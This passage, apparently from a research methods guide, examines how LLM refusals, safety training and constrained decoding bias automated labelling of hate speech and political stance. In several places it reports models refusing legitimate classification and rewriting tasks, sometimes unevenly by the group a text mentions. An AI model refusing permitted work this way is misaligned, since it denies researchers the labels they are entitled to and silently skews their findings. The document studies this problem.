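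Totals can be seriously wrong even when the overall refusal rate is low, especially if the class is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 40 of these but labels the rest correctly. Only 0.4% of the labels are missing, but the count misses two fifths of the hateful posts, and the apparent prevalence falls from 1% to 60 / 9,960, or about 0.6%.

Refusals can also create a false trend. If an updated model refused only 5% of hateful posts in the 1,000-post corpus, the apparent prevalence would rise from 21.3% to 30%, and a user who compared the two results might conclude that hate speech had increased.

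By design, half of the 144 calls to Doubao about China concerned mobilizing requests. Doubao answered only 11 of these 72, but 71 of the 72 others, so mobilizing requests make up just 13.4% (11 of 82) of the answered calls about China. Among the answered calls about foreign and fictional places, the share is still 50%. Someone who classified real messages with this model and dropped the refusals could conclude that people in China rarely try to mobilize each other.

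In other cases the bias is tiny. In the TikTok study, block rates of 4.8% for nudity and 1.1% overall would lower a true nudity share of 5.0% to about 4.8%. Other labelling errors were probably a much bigger problem there, since Gemini's agreement with the human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement).

Some researchers avoid missing rows by treating a refusal as a label. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, had models check posts from the social network Bluesky for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and counted every post that a provider's filter blocked as a violation. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) applies the same rule to 144 refusals in a test on hateful memes. The rule is plausible because filters target much the same content. But in the 1,000-post corpus, it would add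 all 155 refused posts to the 180 that the model labelled hateful, raising the hateful share to 33.5%. That is closer to the truth than 21.3%, but still too high because 35 of the refused posts are benign.

The rule works only if nearly all refused items belong to one class, and that can fail. For *SomaliBench Eval*, a person labelled the 34 items that Claude had refused. Fourteen were refusals by the tested model, three were compliant replies and 17 were unclear, so any single label would have been wrong for at least half of them. (Other ways of recording refusals, and of putting bounds on the true total, come later.)

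### Refusals that depend on the group mentioned

A model may also refuse more often when a text mentions one group rather than another. The evidence comes from generation and rewriting tasks, and none of the studies below measured this in labelling.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 requests for harmful text with a blank for the target, and filled the blank with 41 groups. Only the group's name changed, so differences in refusal must come from the name. Averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the models refused most often for Mexicans among the nationalities, for transgender men and women among the genders, and for Jews among the religions. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians and French people, for men and women, and for Taoists. GPT-4o alone showed no statistically significant difference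 by gender. All the requests deserved a refusal, so the results show uneven protection of the groups more than excessive caution.

In the rewriting study, where refusing was a mistake, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of the dataset, which is the same as dividing the category's refusal rate by the overall rate. The ratio averaged 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. If the overall refusal rate were 10%, the rate would be about 16% for nationality and 8% for gender and sex. Unlike Khorramrouz and Levy, they used real posts, which differ in more than the group they mention, so some of the gap could exist because posts about nationality were more toxic.

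The size of the effect, and whether it appears at all, depends on the model. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) says this of its own results, which come from text generation with Llama 3.1 8B. It also warns that refusals of prompts about North Korea may reflect caution about sanctions rather than bias against a nationality. Its main finding is that dropping refusals from a bias measurement hides that the model refuses one group's prompts more often, while scoring them as ordinary text makes that group look better treated, because a refusal contains no insults.

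If labelling shows the same pattern, comparisons between groups will be wrong even when the groups receive equal amounts of hate. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 posts mention group A and 600 mention group B, and 30% of the posts about each are hateful. The model refuses 70% of the hateful posts about A and 20% of those about B, along with 5% of all benign posts:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
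| Hateful posts | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Hateful posts answered | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Benign posts answered | 266 | 399 | 665 |
| Apparent prevalence | 11.9% | 26.5% | 21.3% |

The totals are the same as before, but group B now seems to receive more than twice as much hate as group A. Correcting with the overall refusal rates of 40% and 5% would fix the corpus total but not this false difference, so the user needs separate refusal rates for each group.

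## Does caution also change the labels a model does give?

A careful user can spot a refusal because the label is missing. Safety training might also have a less visible effect, making a model choose the milder label for a sensitive text or call a harmless text harmful. Several studies have found that errors on such texts tend to go in one direction, but there is much less evidence that safety training causes this pattern.

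### Posts about the war in Ukraine

The idea that cautious models drift towards neutral labels comes largely from two studies of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. For *The Russia–Ukraine War in Chinese Social Media* (2024), Rogers and Zhang collected over 14,000 posts and used GPT-3.5 to label posts as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. They then read the results with subject experts and corrected the labels they thought were wrong. GPT-3.5 had labelled most posts neutral, while the experts considered most of them pro-Russian.

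In a follow-up, Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, gave the same posts and prompt to four open models. Earlier work by Leidinger and Rogers had tested how often these models refused to complete questions that invite stereotypes, such as "Why are Asian parents". This made it possible to check whether the models that refuse more also give more neutral labels:

| Model | Rank by refusals | Rank by neutral labels | Neutral labels on five sample posts |
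|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falcon-7B | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two rankings match, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But all four models labelled most posts neutral, and they differed far less in neutrality than in refusals. Falcon often completed the stereotypes with offensive text, yet its labels were nearly as neutral as Llama's. If refusal training were the main cause of neutral labels, Falcon's should have been noticeably less neutral.

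The experts labelled all five sample posts pro-Russian. The posts illustrate GPT-3.5's errors, so we can't reliably estimate error rates from them. However, the other models also made errors on them that were unrelated to neutrality. One post reported that Russian forces had captured a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother. Falcon labelled it pro-Ukrainian, which looks more like a misreading than caution.

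The expert labels are also open to dispute. Another sample post reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame, and this one arguably fits. The experts may have labelled the post by whose message it served, and the models by its wording. The experts also corrected GPT-3.5's labels rather than labelling the posts without seeing them, so we don't know how well independent experts would have agreed.

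The output format could also have contributed. The prompt asked for an English summary of at most 20 words, followed by the stance, so the model had already written its summary when it chose the stance. A summary that short can easily lose the sarcasm or insult that reveals which side a Chinese post takes.

### Errors in both directions

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct. They labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. For the two tasks with a harmful class, Kotte reports two error rates:

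false benign rate = harmful texts labelled benign / all harmful texts,

false alarm rate = benign texts labelled harmful / all benign texts.

The rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to anything in particular. These are the results with plain task instructions, which Kotte calls the neutral prompt:

| Task | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 0.729 | 0.031 |
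| Offensive language | Mistral | 0.312 | 0.165 |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 0.263 | 0.181 |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 0.065 | 0.533 |

Zephyr missed almost three quarters of the offensive tweets and rarely flagged a harmless one, a pattern Kotte calls leniency bias. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen instead flagged more than half of the benign tweets, which Kotte calls "overcorrection". This raised the apparent prevalence of hate speech from 43.0% to 75.2% with Mistral and 70.6% with Qwen.

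The table only partly supports Kotte's description of Zephyr as lenient and Mistral and Qwen as over-flagging. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen also had higher false benign rates than false alarm rates. A general reluctance or eagerness to use harsh labels would not produce opposite patterns on two such similar tasks.

On abortion, all three models erred in the same direction. By the human labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, 16.4% supported it and 16.1% took neither side. The models found much less opposition whichever of the four prompts Kotte used:

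| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety framing | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Depersonalized | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning before the label | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

With the neutral prompt, the models underestimated opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points and labeled too many tweets "none". Kotte calls this neutrality bias. A researcher using Zephyr's labels would have described a strongly anti-abortion set of tweets as divided.

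The safety framing described the model as committed to avoiding harm, and the depersonalized prompt described it as a text-classification function. If caution caused the over-flagging of hate speech, the safety framing should have increased it and the depersonalized prompt should have reduced it. Both lowered the estimated prevalence for all three models, the safety framing by 2 to 5 points and the depersonalized prompt by 3 to 7. Differences this small may be noise in a sample of 500 tweets. Adding a sentence to a prompt is also a weaker test of the effect of caution than changing the model's training.

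### How Zephyr got the right total

With the neutral prompt, Zephyr's estimate of hate-speech prevalence was exactly right, at 43.0%. The error rates and the sample size imply these counts:

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 147 | 68 | 215 |
| Benign tweets | 68 | 217 | 285 |
| Total | 215 | 285 | 500 |

Zephyr missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 benign ones, so its total count of hateful tweets was correct even though more than a quarter of the individual labels were wrong.

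The match depends on how common hate speech is in the sample. If π is the true prevalence and the model labels every text, then

estimated prevalence = π × (1 − false benign rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate.

If only 10% of the tweets in a corpus were hateful, a model with the same error rates would label about 28% as hateful (0.10 × 0.684 + 0.90 × 0.239). A user who had checked only the total on Kotte's sample would report almost three times the true figure. Changes over time would also look smaller, since a real fall from 43% to 10% would appear as a fall from 43% to 28%.

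### Weak models and disputed labels

Some of the neutrality bias may be ordinary error. When one class makes up two thirds of a sample, mistakes take more tweets away from it than they add, so even a model with no lean underestimates it. Suppose a model is equally accurate on all three stances and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Its accuracy then determines both its macro F1 and the share of tweets it labels as opposed to abortion. The table uses the macro F1 that Kotte reports for each model to work out the share that such even errors would produce:

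| Model | Macro F1 | Opposition with even errors | Opposition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.472 | 43% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 0.650 | 53% | 43.9% |
| Qwen | 0.554 | 48% | 43.9% |

By this rough calculation, ordinary errors account for more than half of each model's shortfall from 67.5%. The remaining gap for Qwen is about 4 points, which could be chance in a sample of 280 tweets. Zephyr's is about 15 points, so it does seem biased away from "against". The calculation can't show whether that bias came from caution, a preference for one label word, or difficulty with tweets that only imply a position.

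Errors spread evenly across the labels can't explain the Weibo results, because they would not turn a minority label into the majority one. But a model that can't interpret a post may default to "neutral", which would look the same as caution in the label totals.

Caution also does not predict which way the errors should go. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 on hate speech that contains no openly hateful words. On two of three datasets, Llama and Mixtral generally labelled more texts as hateful than really were. One benign example was the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack without endorsing it. The researchers did not find the same over-sensitivity on the third dataset, whose benign texts did not combine sensitive groups with sensitive topics in this way. GPT-3.5 instead leaned slightly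 towards missing hate speech.

Llama 2 was the most neutral model on the war posts, but it flagged too much text as hate speech. A fair test of whether caution explains both results has to state beforehand which way caution should shift the labels. Otherwise both could be attributed to caution, since "neutral" avoids taking sides and "hateful" avoids excusing abuse. If missed slurs, false alarms and neutral labels all count as signs of caution, almost any error would support the theory.

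False alarms can have causes other than caution. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. When the labelling prompt mentioned the dialect, the language models gave negative labels to more of the tweets in African-American English. A learned association between a dialect and abuse could produce this result without any safety training.

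Larger models also disagree with each other and with people, so the small size of Kotte's models can't be the whole explanation. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even when the sentence said something positive about the group it named, while other systems gave more weight to the positive message. Whether treating the slur as harmful is a false alarm in these cases depends on the moderation policy.

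*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive people in three age groups find texts. Without examples in the prompt, the 90% confidence intervals contained the human figure only 11.7% of the time. The model did worst for people aged 50 and over. When groups judge the same text differently, a model can seem lenient by one group's standard and harsh by another's.

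*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a test on four hate-speech datasets in which adding an explicit definition to the prompt changed up to 28% of the labels without consistently improving them.

### Comparing models with more and less safety training

If safety training distorts labels, "uncensored" models, which have little of it, should label more accurately than ordinary ones. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found the reverse for hate speech, with 69.0% accuracy for the more heavily aligned models and 64.1% for the others. The gap was much larger in their 2025 preprint, where the aligned models scored 78.7%.

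This counts against the view that removing safeguards gives more objective labels. It doesn't show that safety training improves labels, because the groups contain different models, which may vary in general ability. In the 2026 version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim say the results describe models as deployed, not safety alignment in isolation. Accuracy alone also can't show whether a model leans in one direction, since two models can make the same number of errors in opposite directions.

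Kotte's comparison has the same limitation, because Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen differ in their base models, training data and later tuning. Kotte does not claim to have isolated a cause. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily preference-optimized, meaning it was tuned to favour replies rated better than the alternatives, but this is not the same as heavy safety training.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. It compared two open models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with copies modified to remove their refusal behaviour. The models predicted whether a share price would rise or fall. None refused any of the 21,600 predictions, but the modified copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

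So an intervention aimed at refusals can shift labels on a task where the models refuse nothing. But the labels didn't involve sensitive content, and the task was close to a coin flip, so even a small bias could show up in the labels. Editing a finished model may also have side effects largely unrelated to safety training. The modified Gemma became slightly less confident and the modified Qwen became more confident, which doesn't fit the idea that the edit simply removed caution.

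Studies of models' internal workings suggest that refusing and judging harm are partly separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one internal pattern for how harmful a request is and another for refusing it. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make models refuse without reversing their judgement of harm, while strengthening the harmfulness pattern could make them treat harmless requests as harmful. Safety training could therefore change only refusals or change labels as well, depending on which pattern it affects.

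*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds evidence from 138 models that researchers trained further on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal activity. However, both studies concern requests to the model, and the label a model writes does not always reflect the information in its internal activity. A useful next step would be to have these 84 models and their originals label the same hateful and benign posts.

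### What a controlled comparison would need

The cleanest design would train two versions of one instruction-tuned model, differing only in whether the training data include safety examples. A base model would be a less informative starting point because it may fail simply by not following the labelling instructions. Both versions would label the same posts with the same prompt, and the researchers would compare labels only on posts that neither version refuses. Otherwise, a change in which posts get labels could be mistaken for a change in the labels.

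The human labels should come from several people who have not seen the models' answers. For a stance task, the posts should include many from each side, since a general drift toward neutral labels would reduce both "support" and "oppose" labels. For hate speech, the researchers would need both the false benign rate and the false alarm rate, ideally from several training runs to show how much the rates vary by chance.

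The test also needs an ordinary task with similar labels, such as classifying opinions about phones. Suppose safety training raises the share of neutral labels from 30% to 45% on war posts, and from 30% to 40% on phone reviews of similar difficulty. Ten of the 15 percentage points would reflect a general change in how the model assigns labels, leaving 5 specific to the sensitive topic.

Part of this is already feasible, because some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used these copies from the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, among others, to track how readily models agree with a user's stated opinion. Agreement rose after the initial training in every family, and for the largest OLMo model it rose most sharply when developers trained it on preferred replies. Testing the same copies on hate-speech and stance datasets would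 show at which stage a lean appears. If that stage mixes safety examples with other material, researchers would still have to repeat it without the safety examples to find out whether those examples cause the lean. No one seems to have published either test for sensitive labels.

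## Does forcing a valid format also give the right label?

Models often get a required format wrong when only the prompt describes it. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON through the prompt alone, and 1,126 of 3,997 replies failed a strict check. The most common fault was a code fence, the pair of markers that chat models often put around code. Removing the fence fixed 48% of the affected replies. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit.

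Constrained decoding prevents most invalid replies, but a valid reply can still contain the wrong label. Researchers disagree about whether masking, which removes forbidden tokens at each step, makes wrong labels more likely. Much of the disagreement comes from studies that changed the prompt along with the mask, or that scored invalid replies differently.

### From a list of labels to a mask

A JSON schema describes the fields a JSON object must have and the values they may take. Classification may need only one field, "label", with the permitted values "hateful" and "benign". The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a parser then works out which tokens would make a valid reply impossible. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI,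 Google and Anthropic all offer this kind of structured output.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. The software uses the tokens written so far to find its place in the grammar.
2. It makes a mask, which lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid reply.
3. The model computes its scores for the next token as usual.
4. The software removes the tokens outside the mask and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
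5. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and starts again.

In the simplest case, the mask for the label schema changes like this:

| Reply so far | What the mask permits next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace |
| {"label": " | Any token that begins "hateful" or "benign" |
| {"label": "ben | Tokens that continue "benign" |
| {"label": "benign | The closing quotation mark |

The required format fixes almost all the text before the label. When the mask permits only one token, the software writes it, however low its probability under the model. The token that decides the label therefore comes just after the opening quotation mark instead of at the start of the reply, and the forced text before it works like a prefilled opening. A user who stores probabilities has to read them at this position, because the first token of the reply is now always a brace.

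The guarantee of a valid format depends on the software. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. Some tools also blocked valid output. A short list of labels uses few of these features, but a tool that is too strict could still block the right label. A reply can also hit its token limit before the JSON object is complete. The older "JSON mode" that some providers offer guarantees only valid JSON, so the label field could still contain a word that is not on the list.

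### What masking does to the right answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the probability of sampling the correct answer, under certain conditions. Let Y be the exact text of that answer and p(Y) the probability that the model writes it without a mask. At each step t along this text, let Z(t) be the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits. Rescaling divides each token's probability by Z(t), so the answer's probability with the mask is

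p(Y) / [Z(1) × Z(2) × … × Z(n)].

Each Z(t) is at most 1, so the result is at least p(Y). This holds if the format permits Y and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

When each label is a single token, the mask multiplies the probabilities of the right and wrong labels by the same factor. The added probability comes from replies that would otherwise have been invalid, including any refusals.

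The proof concerns sampling, but many users set the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Nguyen and colleagues did this in most of their own experiments. A similar guarantee holds in this case. If the model would have written the correct label in the permitted format without the mask, the mask doesn't change the output, because each token was already the most probable and is allowed. So if masking changes the label in a reply that was already valid, the prompt probably changed too, or the mask is stricter than the user intended.

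Nguyen and colleagues tested masking on classification by having four small models label IMDb film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". They ran the same prompt without a mask, with a mask that allowed only those two words, and with a mask that banned them and allowed ten alternatives, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing".

| Words permitted | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
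|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no mask) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| The two labels | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| The ten alternatives | 76.0% | 83.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Restricting the models to the two labels barely changed their accuracy, presumably because they almost always wrote one of them anyway. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the mask banned the words that the prompt had asked for. The models then had to choose among words that likely had very low probabilities, which can depend on how common a word is as well as on the sentiment of the review. A similar mismatch can arise by accident, for example if someone renames the labels in the schema but not in the prompt.

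The guarantee applies to one exact string, but several strings can express the same label. Suppose a model classifying a hateful post gives "Hateful" a probability of 50%, "hateful" 10%, "benign" 20% and everything else 20%. A user who ignores capitalization would get the correct label 60% of the time. A mask that permits only the lower-case labels gives "hateful" 10 / 30 = 33% and "benign" 67%. Consistent with the proof, the mask raises the probability of the string "hateful", but it also raises the probability of the wrong label from 20% to 67%.

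Code fences cause the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer inside a code fence as a failure if the schema doesn't allow the fence. They point out that anyone willing to accept such an answer must allow the fence in the schema, or the guarantee no longer applies.

### When a label's first token leads elsewhere

Masking can also distort the choice between two permitted labels. Suppose the labels are "non-hateful" and "hate", and for one post the model gives the first token "non" a probability of 0.6 and "hate" 0.4. After "hate" the model always stops. After "non" it continues to "non-hateful" only a tenth of the time, and otherwise writes something else, such as "non-English text". Without masking, "hate" is therefore more likely than "non-hateful", at 0.4 against 0.06. Masking blocks the other continuations of "non", which raises the probability of "non-hateful" to 0.6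 and makes it the more likely label.

| | "non-hateful" | "hate" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the label follows | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the whole label | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Share among the two labels | 13% | 87% |
| Result of step-by-step masking | 60% | 40% |

If the software generated replies without a mask and kept only the valid ones, 87% of those would be "hate". With masking, the software picks "non" as the first token 60% of the time, and the mask then forces it to complete "non-hateful". With masking at a temperature of 0, it would choose "non-hateful" every time.

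This is consistent with the proof. If "hate" is correct, masking has not lowered its probability, which stays at 0.40. But "non-hateful" has gained the 0.54 that would have gone to invalid replies beginning with "non". Without the mask, the user would at least have seen that those replies were invalid.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking distorts label probabilities because it divides each one by a number that depends on that label's tokens. Dividing every label's probability by the same number, the total probability of all permitted labels, gives the correct shares. The two methods agree when each label is a single token after which the model always stops.

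*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model considers all strings of five binary digits equally likely. The grammar permits only 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. Each should have a probability of 1/17. But with masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and can then only produce 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) aims to remove this distortion while still guaranteeing a valid format. The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.1 after "non" and 1 after "hate", so the corrected weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which match the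 whole-label probabilities.

Computing this chance exactly is impractical for long outputs because they have too many possible continuations. ASAp, the algorithm in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, therefore begins as ordinary masking and uses its earlier samples to learn which openings tend to lead to invalid text. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for good complete outputs.

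Classification rarely needs such methods, because the list of labels is short. Scoring each whole label, including the closing quotation mark, and then rescaling the scores gives the correct shares, but this requires an interface that can score any string the user supplies. Users without such an interface can choose better label names.

Labels that share a first token can cause errors even without a mask. Suppose a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.40, "very positive" 0.32 and "very negative" 0.28. "Neutral" is the most likely label, but the first token "very" has a total probability of 0.60. At a temperature of 0, the software picks "very" and then "positive". In a large corpus, it would mislabel many neutral texts as "very positive" or "very negative".

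The studies above don't measure how often such errors occur in real labelling. The low rate of reversals in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* is a poor guide to that frequency, because SUPPORTS and REFUTES begin quite distinctively.

### Does a required format make models less accurate?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several ways of getting a structured reply, including JSON mode, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. JSON mode often did badly on the reasoning tasks. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words, its accuracy fell from 56.7% in free text to 1.8% in JSON mode.

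The classification results were much better. The tasks were to choose among 49 diagnoses, judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, identify the kind of stereotype in a passage, and sort financial texts into five categories. Each cell shows accuracy in free text, then in JSON mode:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 44.1% → 51.9% | 41.6% → 84.9% | 12.0% → 22.6% |
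| Sports sentences | 67.2% → 76.8% | 79.9% → 77.8% | 69.5% → 72.1% |
| Stereotypes | 72.7% → 78.1% | 68.6% → 67.2% | 65.3% → 74.6% |
| Financial texts | 63.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 66.8% | 60.3% → 54.8% |

JSON mode raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. Tam and colleagues suggest that it restricted the models to the possible answers, while free text let them stray from them. The paper is best known for the losses it found on reasoning tasks, but its classification results mostly favour the structured format.

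The order of the fields explains at least part of the collapse on the last-letter task. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply, so it answered before reasoning. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, got 86.1% on the same task with a full JSON schema and 83.1% in free text. Geng and colleagues put the reasoning field first when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks. Masking left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 4 points, depending on the task and the software.

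Later work also attributes most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, and measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it with masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The request seemed to change how the models reasoned, and answers flipped from right to wrong most often when the structured reply was much shorter or longer than the free-form one.

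Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, so the extra loss of 1.6 points doesn't contradict it. The mask also covered the models' reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. In the XML version, the rules banned "<" and ">" from the reasoning, although models often need them in mathematics. Lee and colleagues also tried to recover answers from invalid replies, so without the mask, a reply could count as correct even if it broke the format.

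Nguyen and colleagues scored invalid replies as wrong, which makes masking look better. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when a mask enforced it. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its replies passed the format check. The mask did not improve the model's arithmetic, and a more lenient parser might have recovered many of the missing answers. A user who already has such a parser should expect a smaller gain from masking.

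Small models may have more trouble with strict formats. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. A schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The two Qwen models did worse with the schema. The third model, SmolLM2, did better with it because it performed badly when the prompt only asked for JSON.

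In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. All its replies were valid with or without the mask, but masking lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the prompt and settings were identical and the mask permitted the exact text of the correct replies, masking should not have caused the drop. The mask may have forbidden the spacing or field order the model normally uses, or the prompts may have differed. Ray's comparison does not isolate the cause, so it is weak evidence that masking itself harms small models. The result does show why the share of valid replies is a poor measure of quality.

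*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also attributes failures to limits on what a model can handle rather than to the format. It cites a causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Newer commercial models seem to cope well with enforced formats. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average when a mask enforced JSON than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. It often wrote placeholders instead of solving the problems, perhaps because its developers had mainly trained it on JSON.

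Complex schemas cause other problems. Ferguson and colleagues had six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extract data from PDF documents using schemas with up to 369 fields. Switching to the providers' structured-output modes lowered the share of valid results from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

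Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may leave the model less capacity to read the document. That seems doubtful, since separate software computes the mask. They also moved the schema out of the prompt when they switched modes, so the models may have lost useful instructions.

Masking itself is unlikely to reduce a capable model's accuracy much when the schema has a single label field and the prompt describes it clearly. But there is little direct evidence for classification. It comes mainly from 2024 models and from small models labelling film reviews, so accuracy on hateful or violent posts needs to be tested separately.

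### Choosing the fields and label names

If the schema asks for a reason, the reason should come before the label. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the label cannot influence it. In a small test of four models, Ray found 26.8% accuracy with only an answer field and 36.5% with a reasoning field as well. Accuracy was highest, at 40.7%, when the model solved the problem without a required format and formatted the answer afterwards. The order in the actual replies is worth checking, since GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer first even when prompts asked for the reason first.

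A reasoning field isn't always worth the extra tokens. Reasoning models have usually reached an answer before they start the JSON object, and labelling a clear film review may need no explanation. A field that is too short could lose information, as may have happened with the 20-word summaries in the study of Weibo posts. A written reason also makes the label's probability less useful for finding doubtful cases.

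For difficult texts, the user can let the model answer freely and then ask it to convert the answer into JSON. Lee and colleagues compared this two-step method with a single structured reply in 72 cases. The two-step method was significantly more accurate in 42 of them and significantly less accurate in 2, but it uses roughly twice as many tokens.

The prompt should describe the format even when a mask enforces it. Lee and colleagues left out masking without format instructions because it produced incoherent output. The label names in the prompt should match the schema exactly, including capitals.

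Each label should begin with a different token, preferably one that rarely begins anything else in that position. "Hateful" and "benign" are safer than "hate" and "non-hateful", because "non" can begin many other words. A sentiment scale could use "terrible", "bad", "neutral", "good" and "excellent", each defined in the prompt, instead of having two labels that begin with "very". Short ordinary words are usually better than codes such as A and B, which can lower accuracy.

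Labels that look different can share a first token, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can split a label differently after a quotation mark. The user should therefore run the complete JSON object through the model's own tokenizer and check where each label begins.

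## What happens to a refusal when only labels are allowed?

When the format permits only labels, a user can receive a label for a text that the model would otherwise have refused to classify. The refusal can disappear in two ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

A mask can remove a refusal that the model was most likely to give, as with the "I" in the earlier example. The refusal can still be seen in the original probabilities if the software stores them.

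An instruction to reply with only a letter or a label can also keep the refusal from forming. The instruction is part of the prompt, so it changes the probabilities themselves, and "I" may be unlikely before any masking. (Prefilling can have a similar effect.) The last column of this table shows what such an instruction might do to the same post:

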